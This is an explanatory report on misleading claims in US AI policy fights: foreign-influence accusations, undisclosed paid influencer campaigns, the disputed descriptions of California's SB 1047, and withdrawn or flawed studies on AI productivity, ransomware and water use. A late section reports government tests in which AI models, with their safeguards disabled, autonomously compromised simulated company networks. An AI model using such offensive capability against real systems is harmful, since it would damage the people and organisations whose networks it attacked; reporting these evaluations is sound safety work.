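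The three letters asked for an investigation, which is a reasonable way to find out whether groups have broken disclosure laws. But the letters share a main source, so they are not three independent reasons for concern.

Some industry groups used a still weaker test, the location of an account. They gave Axios examples of critical posts from South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admitted they could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies. One post described water failures near a Meta data center in Georgia and was based on reporting like that in the New York Times. The account's location doesn't show that China controlled it or that the post was false.

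Abbott's decision helps test the theory because he is a Republican who had reversed his position. When Fox News asked whether China was driving genuine concern about data centers, Abbott said that China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted after listening to constituents. Politicians don't always know or admit what influenced them, but his explanation fits the polls and the crowds at local hearings.

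### "Psy-op" accusations in both countries

In August and September 2026, prominent Americans also began to describe calls to slow AI development as "psy-ops". The term is short for psychological operations, planned efforts by a military or government to influence people abroad, but people online now use it for almost any message they consider inauthentic.

*US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) collects examples of these accusations. Elon Musk called a widely read resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, a psyop. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, argued that the American campaign for a pause must be manufactured because China has no similar groups. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called the argument over data centers "a documented psyop". Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy"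 against AI and data centers pleased only China.

Sacks's argument is weak because the Chinese government restricts many kinds of independent campaigning. China would probably have few public campaigns for a pause whether the American movement was sincere or manufactured, so their absence is almost no evidence either way.

Chinese commentators have made the reverse accusation. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "Pacing the Frontier", the state-owned Global Times described a "silent AI Cold War" intended to hold back China's development. Asked about Amodei's concerns on 14 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering". A commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV argued that US efforts to restrain other countries' AI would not look sincere until American companies faced real scrutiny at home.

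These statements count somewhat against the theory that Beijing is behind American calls to slow down, since Chinese officials and state media were publicly attacking such calls. They don't disprove it, because a government can promote abroad an argument it rejects at home. Readers can assess one criticism in the CCTV-affiliated commentary without knowing anyone's hidden motives, by checking what US law requires of AI companies.

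The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the 1980s faced similar accusations. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of the freeze. A Soviet-backed organization did fund some Western peace groups. But the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said on its behalf that Soviet agents had "no significant influence on the nuclear freeze movement". Evidence of foreign support for part of a movement doesn't establish foreign control of the whole movement.

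### How an accusation can discredit true information

Accusations like these may make true information easier to dismiss, an effect known as the liar's dividend. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who introduced the term, argued that false denials become more plausible as the public learns more about fabricated material.

Kaylyn Schiff and Daniel Schiff, who ran the email experiment with state legislators, tested this idea with Natália Bueno in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Their five survey experiments involved more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real political scandal. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, while others saw a different response or none.

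The false denials either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both kinds increased support for the politician, including among people from the other party, and helped more than apologizing or staying silent. They worked against written reports but had little effect against video. The researchers did not find that the denials reduced general trust in the media.

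These experiments tested politicians defending themselves to the public. No comparable experiment appears to have tested whether a planning board discounts residents after an investor calls them foreign agents. The second form of denial is close to what O'Leary did, since it shifts attention from whether a complaint is true to who is behind it. Much of the case against a data center is made in documents such as utility filings and letters, which may be easier to dismiss than a video of brown tap water.

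True information can also lose credibility because a foreign source repeats it, even if nobody calls it false. Suppose a commissioner reads a utility's filing and estimates a 70% chance that a data center will raise local bills, then learns that Chinese accounts have been posting the same warning. If the accounts' operators would have posted it whether or not it was true, their posts have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate should stay at 70%. If the commissioner lowered it to 40% because of who posted the warning, the operators would have distorted the decision, probably in a direction they didn't intend.

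When judging how many residents object, the commissioner should exclude posts from fake accounts, because those accounts are not constituents. In the operation Linvill examined, that would exclude about 90 posts in a nationwide debate.

False accusations can also protect real foreign operations. O'Leary's claims were so far from the truth that the staff of Alliance for a Better Utah laughed and made a fundraising video mocking the claims. Utah residents who remember this may be slower to believe the next warning about Chinese influence, even if it comes with evidence.

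## Paid advocacy and misleading claims about AI bills

Companies and campaign groups in the United States have also tried to influence AI policy without revealing who was paying. Most of the material they paid for contained no obvious lie. An article that praises a chip sale may be accurate in every sentence, but readers will give it too much weight if they don't know that someone paid for it. An influencer who earns money per click has a reason to share the article whether or not its argument is sound, so the post is very weak evidence for the argument, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. When twenty influencers share it in one week, a congressional aide may count twenty separate opinions even though one client paid for all the posts.

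In 2018, before legislatures were debating AI safety bills, the risk researcher Seth Baum argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* that companies could profit from encouraging doubt about the dangers of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), much as tobacco companies had done with smoking. Baum thought most of the doubt at that time was honest. In a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum warned that false beliefs on the subject could lead developers into bad decisions. Claims about a bill are easier to check than claims about superintelligence were, because anyone can read the bill, while superintelligence did not exist.

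### How tracking links exposed the Urban Legend campaigns

For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X promoted articles about AI, mostly with no sign that they were being paid. Philip Dowdell traced their posts to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company, in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026). The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and so has an interest in exposing the industry's tactics. Dowdell released the underlying data, so others can check the work.

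The investigation relied on tracking links. A reader who clicked on an influencer's shortened link went first to mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article. A company that pays per click needs a system like this to know whom to pay. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, counting each promoted web page as one campaign.

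Two clues connect the address to Urban Legend. In 2022, WIRED identified another web domain as the company's, and links on that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the newer links also ended in a tag listing "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and none listed only a different source.

There is strong evidence that the group was paid, but no direct evidence of payment for any one post. An archived copy of Urban Legend's web code from December 2023 contains terms that promise creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. An influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also invited followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. The company declined to comment.

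It is less clear who the clients were. One post was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. Several helped Nvidia, for example by praising sales of its H200 chips to China. Nvidia may have paid for these, but so could a group that favoured the sales for its own reasons. The campaigns also contradicted each other. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which Brockman is unlikely to have wanted to fund, while three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Urban Legend probably had several clients with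 different aims.

Some of the articles themselves look paid for. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. Lyceum launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial from its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. Someone may have arranged the article and its promotion together, although a promoter could also have found the article soon after it was published.

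Earlier suspicions of paid campaigns rested on less evidence. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, inferred from similar posts that about a dozen influencers had coordinated attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to countries such as China. Its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, publicly accused Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, of using "paid minions". When some of the same influencers turned to data center rules in Florida, Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* acknowledged that the overlap was "not a smoking gun". People who agree often copy each other's wording without being paid, but they are much less likely to have personal tracking codes from the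 same marketing company.

None of these investigations measured whether the posts changed a vote, or whether any legislator saw them.

### Three disputed claims about California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener amended the bill several times, so an accurate claim about one draft might not be true of the next.

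The angriest argument was over whether developers could go to jail. Drafts from mid-2024 required them to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the startup investor Y Combinator had organised a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Senator Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury means knowingly lying, so honest mistakes and wrong predictions would not count.

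The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that this was "generally correct", but argued that company officers would have to swear to judgments about vague risks and might face charges for leaving out a remote one. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison.

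Wiener was right about the sentence in Y Combinator's letter. A prosecutor would have had to prove that an officer knew a statement was false, so failing to foresee a problem would not have been enough to convict. Unjustified investigations were a reasonable but much smaller worry. An earlier warning from Andreessen Horowitz, that misrepresenting a model's abilities "could land a developer in jail for perjury", was accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a signed statement of compliance and did not mention perjury.

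The two sides also disagreed about how the bill would affect startups. Wiener wrote that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called this incorrect, because the bill also covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) "regardless of training costs". Wiener mentioned the fine-tuning rule in one part of his letter but left it out of others. The firm's phrase was literally true of the July draft, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but its description omitted that the rule applied only above 3 × 10^25 computing operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at that threshold would cost about $30 million, far more than a small startup could spend on one model.

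The firm also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under the fine-tuning rule. This was a fair criticism of the July draft, and the final text addressed it by setting a minimum cost of $10 million. The firm had less support for its claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The final text placed the duties on developers, and a person who made a small change to someone else's model did not count as a developer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concludes that the firm had misread the definition of "developer".

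The third dispute was over open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, said this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't control a model after they release it. Wiener answered the same objection on 1 July, saying a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. The draft was less clear than that, because the amendment limited the duty to modified versions and copies "controlled by a developer" but the text also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings therefore declines to call Li's claim a misrepresentation. The final text applied the limit to covered models too. It could still have discouraged open releases, because a jury might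 have decided that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions showed a lack of reasonable care.

Supporters misdescribed the bill too. Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. According to Brookings, the bill originally allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and the final amendments removed that power at Anthropic's request. Even the final text allowed penalties for violations that created an imminent threat.

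The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division", the proposed regulator. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, called the division "eliminated in name only". Both descriptions were selective, because the final text removed the division but would have split some of its work between a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and an existing state agency.

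Some disputed claims probably changed the bill. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. One early draft did set a strict standard, requiring a developer to affirm that its model would "not come close to possessing a hazardous capability". By the time a group of Caltech researchers called such certainty virtually impossible, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. The final text required "reasonable care" instead, and Brookings thinks the misrepresentation probably contributed to the change.

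There is no comparable evidence about the veto. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so he evidently did not accept the claim that it would burden small startups.

### Newer fights over state and federal rules

California's later AI safety law, SB 53, addressed the argument about honest mistakes. According to an Assembly analysis, amendments exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

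In 2025 the main dispute moved to federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for it. Build American AI says more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters have joined its list. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar per name. The people on the list appear to be mostly real, unlike many of the commenters in the net neutrality case, but it's hard to tell what they support. Some ads said "Congress must act now" or called for a national standard without describing it. The group also gave supporters a template letter for asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone who wanted strict national rules could have signed up and been counted among the supporters lobbyists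 cite when they argue for weaker ones.

Transformer makes a similar criticism of the other side. Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was then valued at $380 billion.

Build American AI has also used less open methods. It paid influencers through a marketing agency whose goal, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete, was to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans' safety. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the effort sought "left-of-center" influencers and did not disclose who was paying. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that in June 2026 Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had run several anonymous accounts on X. The admission does not establish whether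 the group's leaders knew about the accounts.

It is also hard to tell whom these groups represent. OpenAI says it has never funded Leading the Future and that Brockman gave $25 million personally. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leamer may have been loosely counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. A legislator who hears from Build American AI still can't tell whether its position is OpenAI's.

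Leading the Future criticised a "patchwork" of state rules and spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, another AI safety law. It then endorsed the act in 2026. The original objection may still have been sincere, because New York had by then amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, which reduced the patchwork. An official can test a complaint about conflicting state rules by listing what each state requires and checking where a company could not comply with both.

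### Accusations against safety advocates

Opponents of AI regulation say that wealthy donors have manufactured the fear of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks accused Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polling in which people in China were far more positive about AI than Americans were. The foundation replied that it supports nonpartisan work and sees both enormous potential and unprecedented risks in AI, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

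The polling does little to support Sacks. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that 83% of people in China considered AI products more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States, but the figures for Canada and the Netherlands were about as low as the American figure. Countries differ in their media, politics and economic growth, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one foundation's grants. A better test would compare similar audiences who had and had not seen the material the foundation funded.

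The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Unlike the secret Urban Legend campaigns, the programme is advertised on the institute's website, but viewers benefit from that openness only if the videos also name their funder. Some of the videos discuss how fast AI is improving or describe odd behaviour by existing systems, and viewers can check those claims regardless of who paid for them.

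The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism of using grants to shape news coverage. Both have a stake in the dispute, since The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, whose articles Urban Legend's influencers promoted, and Tarbell publishes Transformer. A funder can influence the news just by paying for more stories about one kind of risk. But The Dossier itself notes that the grant-funded articles end with a line naming Tarbell, whereas the unsigned piece in Upward News had no such line.

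Some critics object to the content as well as the funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who often criticises AI safety groups, described two earlier films by the campaigner Tristan Harris as "full of misinformation and nonsensical hyperbole". A critic can establish misinformation by quoting a statement from a film and showing that it is false, but hyperbole is harder to establish when experts disagree about how large the danger is.

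Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that hurt smaller competitors. An opponent of SB 1047 quoted by Chamber of Progress called the bill an attempt at "regulatory capture" by large companies with closed models. In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53 partly because the bill spared smaller firms. The law imposes lighter reporting duties on developers with revenue under $500 million.

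The history of SB 1047 doesn't fit well with the accusation that large AI developers promote regulation for commercial gain. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill, which would be surprising if large developers stood to gain from it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement. A company might still want rules that it could meet easily and its rivals could not, so this evidence doesn't rule out a commercial motive for every company on every bill. But a commercial motive would not show that a warning was false.

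### How companies manage what regulators know

Companies can influence a regulator that depends on them for information, even without exaggerating or denying anything. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They define regulatory capture as policy that serves an industry at the public's expense, which is narrower than industry influence in general. Nine of the experts described "information management", in which companies control what policymakers learn, for example by sharing some findings and withholding others. The interviews show that experts worry about this but can't show how often it succeeds.

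Forcing companies to disclose more can lead them to report too much. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would respond to SB 1047 by listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. The firm had an interest in defeating the bill, but the research it cited on financial analysts is consistent with the reviews of information overload described earlier. Asking companies to rank their risks and explain the ranking would help, although the companies would then decide which risks to put first.

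### Telling disagreement, spin and falsehood apart

An official who hears a startling claim about a bill should find the draft that was current at the time and look for the relevant clause. If the clause contradicts the claim on every reasonable reading, the claim is false, as Y Combinator's sentence about jail was. A false claim isn't necessarily a lie, since the speaker may have misread the bill or relied on someone else's summary. If the clause supports two readings, as the shutdown rule did, the drafting is at fault and an amendment can fix it.

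A claim can match a bill's text and still be misleading. The official should ask what the speaker left out and whether a reasonable listener would change their mind on hearing it. The phrase "regardless of training costs" is misleading by this test because it leaves out the computing threshold, which would reassure most people. A promise that a bill covers only models costing $100 million is also misleading if the bill covers fine-tuning that costs $10 million.

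When both sides accept the same description of the bill and still disagree, they are arguing about values or predictions. One such disagreement, which fact-checking cannot settle, is whether to regulate the developers of AI models or only the people who use them.

Many statements mix these categories. Y Combinator argued that companies would leave California because SB 1047 would not apply to developers elsewhere, and Wiener called this false. The final text did not limit its definition of a developer by location, which supports Wiener on the bill's coverage. However, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the US Constitution would stop California from enforcing it that widely. The claim that companies would leave was a prediction, and it can't be tested because the bill was vetoed.

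## Faulty studies and claims about what AI does and costs

Claims about what AI does, or how much water it uses, are harder to check than claims about legislation because they usually depend on data that only a few people have seen. Four prominent claims from 2024 and 2025 turned out to be wrong or badly supported. Three exaggerated AI's benefits, dangers or water use, and the fourth probably made AI look less useful than it was. No secret campaign was behind any of them, and one reached Congress through its own research staff.

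### A materials study that reached Congress

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described more than 1,000 scientists at a US company that had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

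The study's design made these numbers persuasive. The company reportedly gave the tool to some scientists before others, so those still waiting formed a natural comparison group. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic all covered the findings, according to Futurism. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, but it had not been peer-reviewed.

On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, presented the paper as one of three examples in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). The briefing included the 44% figure but not the fact that the paper was a preprint. Five days later Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper in a speech, *The transformative power of AI* (2025), as evidence that AI helps the best performers most.

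By then MIT was already conducting a confidential review of the paper, which began in early February after a computer scientist raised questions in January. Neither Lagarde nor the congressional analyst could have known this.

On 16 May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Student privacy law prevented MIT from publishing what its review found, so the public still doesn't know where the data came from or whether the experiment took place. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, said they went public because the paper was already affecting projections about AI and science.

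The Congressional Research Service removed the study and told readers why in a revised briefing dated the same day as MIT's statement. In the original briefing, two studies found that AI helped less experienced workers most, while the removed study found that it helped the strongest scientists most. The analyst took this disagreement as a sign of how much remained unknown. The revised briefing keeps the sentence about how much is unknown, although the two remaining studies agree on who benefits most.

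Lagarde's speech was still on the central bank's website in July 2026, with the citation and no correction to warn readers. She also cited studies of entrepreneurs and investors, so her point didn't depend on this paper alone. Others who used the paper would each have had to make their own correction. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a post by a materials physicist, reports that dozens of academic works had cited it and that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had used it.

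The congressional analyst chose the three studies because each compared workers who had an AI tool with similar workers who were still waiting for it. This is a sensible way to choose among honestly reported studies, but it doesn't protect against dishonest reporting, because someone can describe a good experiment without running it. After such a withdrawal, an official should go back to whatever they believed before reading the paper. Data of unknown origin have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so neither the data nor their withdrawal shows whether AI speeds up science.

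### How eight criminal groups became 80% of attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper released in April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked with a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

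The researchers attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in their records, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. They listed eight such groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and the eight groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers therefore counted every attack by a listed group as an AI attack, whether or not anyone had found signs of AI in it. By this method, all of a gang's attacks would count even if it had used a chatbot only once, to polish a ransom note.

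The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also poor. For four of the eight, the researchers cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, as Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, they cited a web page whose title warned that AI-driven attacks were coming in 2025, which is after the period they were counting. Only the source for FunkSec has a title that describes the group as already using AI. The 80% falls quickly when the weakest evidence is removed:

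| Groups counted as using AI | Attacks | Share of all 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2,272 | 81% |
| All except the four backed by advisories that don't mention AI | 565 | 20% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 3% |

The lower rows show only how much of the headline figure came from labeling whole groups. They are not better estimates of how much ransomware used AI, because criminals don't announce which tools they use, and some groups left out of a row may well have used AI without leaving a trace.

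The claim had already become stronger inside the paper. One table lists attacks "linked to AI-enabled Threat Actors", while the executive summary says that AI "drives" 80% of attacks and the title calls them "AI-Driven". Journalists adopted the stronger wording. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* presented every attack that the researchers had not linked to AI as one known not to involve it.

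Security specialists criticized the paper in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called it "almost complete nonsense" and noted that it described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as driven by AI. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017. By 31 October the school had taken the paper offline. Michael Siegel, its lead author, responded that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). That aim is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the paper's figure, which was given to two decimal places.

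The correction was much vaguer than the claim. MIT Sloan had promoted the paper in an article on its website, which it then rewrote and, as Techzine reported, gave a more neutral title. In the editor's note on the rewritten article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the school says only that it removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". A reader who came back to check the 80% figure would not learn that anyone had disputed it. TechRadar reported the withdrawal in an article by the journalist who had covered the original claim, but in March 2026 the earlier article still had no correction.

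No hearing, bill or official report appears to have cited the 80% figure. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025), published the same month the paper came down, used a different figure from IBM, that one in six data breaches in 2025 involved AI-driven attacks. The committee's staff may have rejected the 80% figure or never seen it. The two figures can't be compared directly, because many data breaches don't involve ransomware.

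### The 95% of companies with "zero return"

In July 2025 Project NANDA, a research project at MIT, published a report on how businesses were using generative AI. It stated that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". According to PPC Land, the researchers had reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

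The report does little to explain how the researchers got from this material to 95%, as BigDATAwire complained. It also uses the figure to measure different things. One sentence says 95% of organisations have no return. The next says 5% of pilot projects are earning millions and the rest have no measurable effect on profit. A later passage says only 5% of custom-built AI tools go into regular use.

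These statements mean different things. If 100 companies each run ten pilots and one pilot at each company pays off, 90% of the pilots have failed, but every company has had some return. "No measurable effect" is also weaker than "zero", because a company that saves its staff an hour a day but never records it will show no gain in its accounts. BigDATAwire reports that the researchers counted pilots without lasting profit gains as failures, even when they had brought some benefit.

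Another result in the report is hard to reconcile with the headline. Projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for projects that companies built themselves. If a third of in-house projects reach deployment, "only 5% of custom tools" must refer to a much narrower group of tools or a much stricter test of success.

The samples were small for such a precise claim. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. If the researchers had picked the 52 at random and three had reported a return, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of successful organisations would run from about 2% to 16%. The survey doesn't help much, because its respondents were attending industry conferences, and the organisations they work for aren't typical of businesses in general.

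The press left out most of this when it repeated the figure. Fortune (2025) covered the report in August under a headline about failing pilots, though the article referred to 95% of companies. It also quoted the lead author, Aditya Challapally, as saying that some large companies' pilots and some young startups were "really excelling". The report attributed the failures to a "learning gap" in tools and organisations, not to the quality of the models, so a legislator who cited the 95% as proof that AI doesn't work would be contradicting the report. That explanation also deserves some caution because, as BigDATAwire notes, the project has ties to companies that are developing new technology for AI agents and would benefit if businesses decided that their current tools couldn't learn.

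Unlike the other two papers, the NANDA report does not appear to have been withdrawn, and no hearing, bill or official report appears to rely on it. The report is poorly supported, but a large majority of companies may in fact have seen little return on their spending by mid-2025, since new technology often takes years to pay off.

All three claims circulated under MIT's name, though the university's involvement varied widely. One was a student's paper, and another had two authors from a private company. neonvagabond.xyz's *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, which reproduces a critique from LinkedIn, says it was unclear how far MIT's faculty had been involved in the NANDA report. An office that guarded against epistemic flooding by reading only work from well-known institutions would not have screened out any of the three.

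### A thousandfold error about water

Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI and its industry, that a data center Google planned for Cerrillos, a district of Greater Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. The comparison was wrong by a factor of about a thousand because of a confusion between litres and cubic metres (a cubic metre is 1,000 litres). Hao acknowledged the mistake after the writer Andy Masley challenged the comparison in November 2025.

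A reader could have caught this error without seeing any documents, because no single building uses as much water as the claim implies. If each resident used only 100 litres a day, the district would use 8.8 million litres. A thousand times that is 8.8 billion litres a day, or about 100 cubic metres a second, which is more than the average flow of the Thames through London.

With only the units corrected, the data center could still use about as much water as the people living around it. That might be serious in a dry region, so residents may still have had reason to worry. But the error gives developers an easy reply to anyone who raises water use at a hearing, including people who have never read the book. No official document appears to have used the thousandfold comparison, but a county board that relied on it could have refused a permit over a physically impossible effect.

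### What a test score can support

A sound test with an accurate score can also mislead officials if someone claims more than the test shows. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, suggests asking three questions about any claim that an AI system can do something: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match?

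Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the subject get only about 65% of the questions right. When a model scores well, some developers say it has achieved graduate-level reasoning. The researchers compare three claims that someone might base on the same score.

The narrowest claim is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and scores on it are in line with results on other graduate-level tests. A broader claim, that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, would need evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions where the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing one. The broadest claim, that the model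 has general reasoning ability, is largely unsupported. A developer would have to show, for example, that GPQA scores correlate with performance on logic puzzles or philosophical arguments.

The gap widens because the claims move from something a test can measure directly to something abstract. A high score on an arithmetic test is good evidence that a model can replace a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent, since no one can measure intelligence directly and a calculator would pass the same test.

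Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already provides for using benchmark results to classify models by risk. If a safety benchmark doesn't measure what matters, regulators may approve a dangerous system or restrict a harmless one.

The ratings of GPQA are subjective, as the raters themselves say, and another expert might rate the middle claim more generously. Even the strictest rating concerns only the evidence for a claim. A model with an excellent GPQA score may be able to reason very well, but the score isn't enough to establish that, so reading "not supported" as "not true" also claims more than the evidence allows.

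The three questions expose some of the other faulty claims. Siegel and colleagues claimed that AI drove individual attacks, but they checked only whether a group was on their list. The NANDA researchers made a claim about organisations in general after talking to 52 of them. But the questions would not have exposed the materials paper, because its claim matched the experiment it described. Somebody had to doubt that the data were real to catch the problem.

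### When true findings expire

Some findings mislead officials only because they are out of date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed.

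An adviser writing a briefing for ministers that summer could have correctly reported that a model had taken over a small network with weak defences. By December, an official relying on that briefing would have badly underestimated the danger. Nobody would have issued a correction, because the briefing was accurate when it was written.

The December result is easy to exaggerate as well. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. A summary that leaves out these conditions would suggest that the models could do the same to any well-guarded company.

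The ransomware paper was wrong about attacks in 2023 and 2024. But given these results, an official who concluded from its withdrawal that warnings about AI and hacking were marketing would have been poorly prepared for what models could do two years later.

The two studies that the Congressional Research Service kept in its corrected briefing are about older AI tools. One followed customer support agents who used an assistant built on GPT-3 technology in 2020 and 2021. The other followed programmers who received GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, in 2022 and 2023. Nobody has cast doubt on either study the way MIT did on the third. But the briefing came out in 2025, so members of Congress were reading about tools that were two to five years old, and the evidence is even older for anyone who reads it at the end of 2026.

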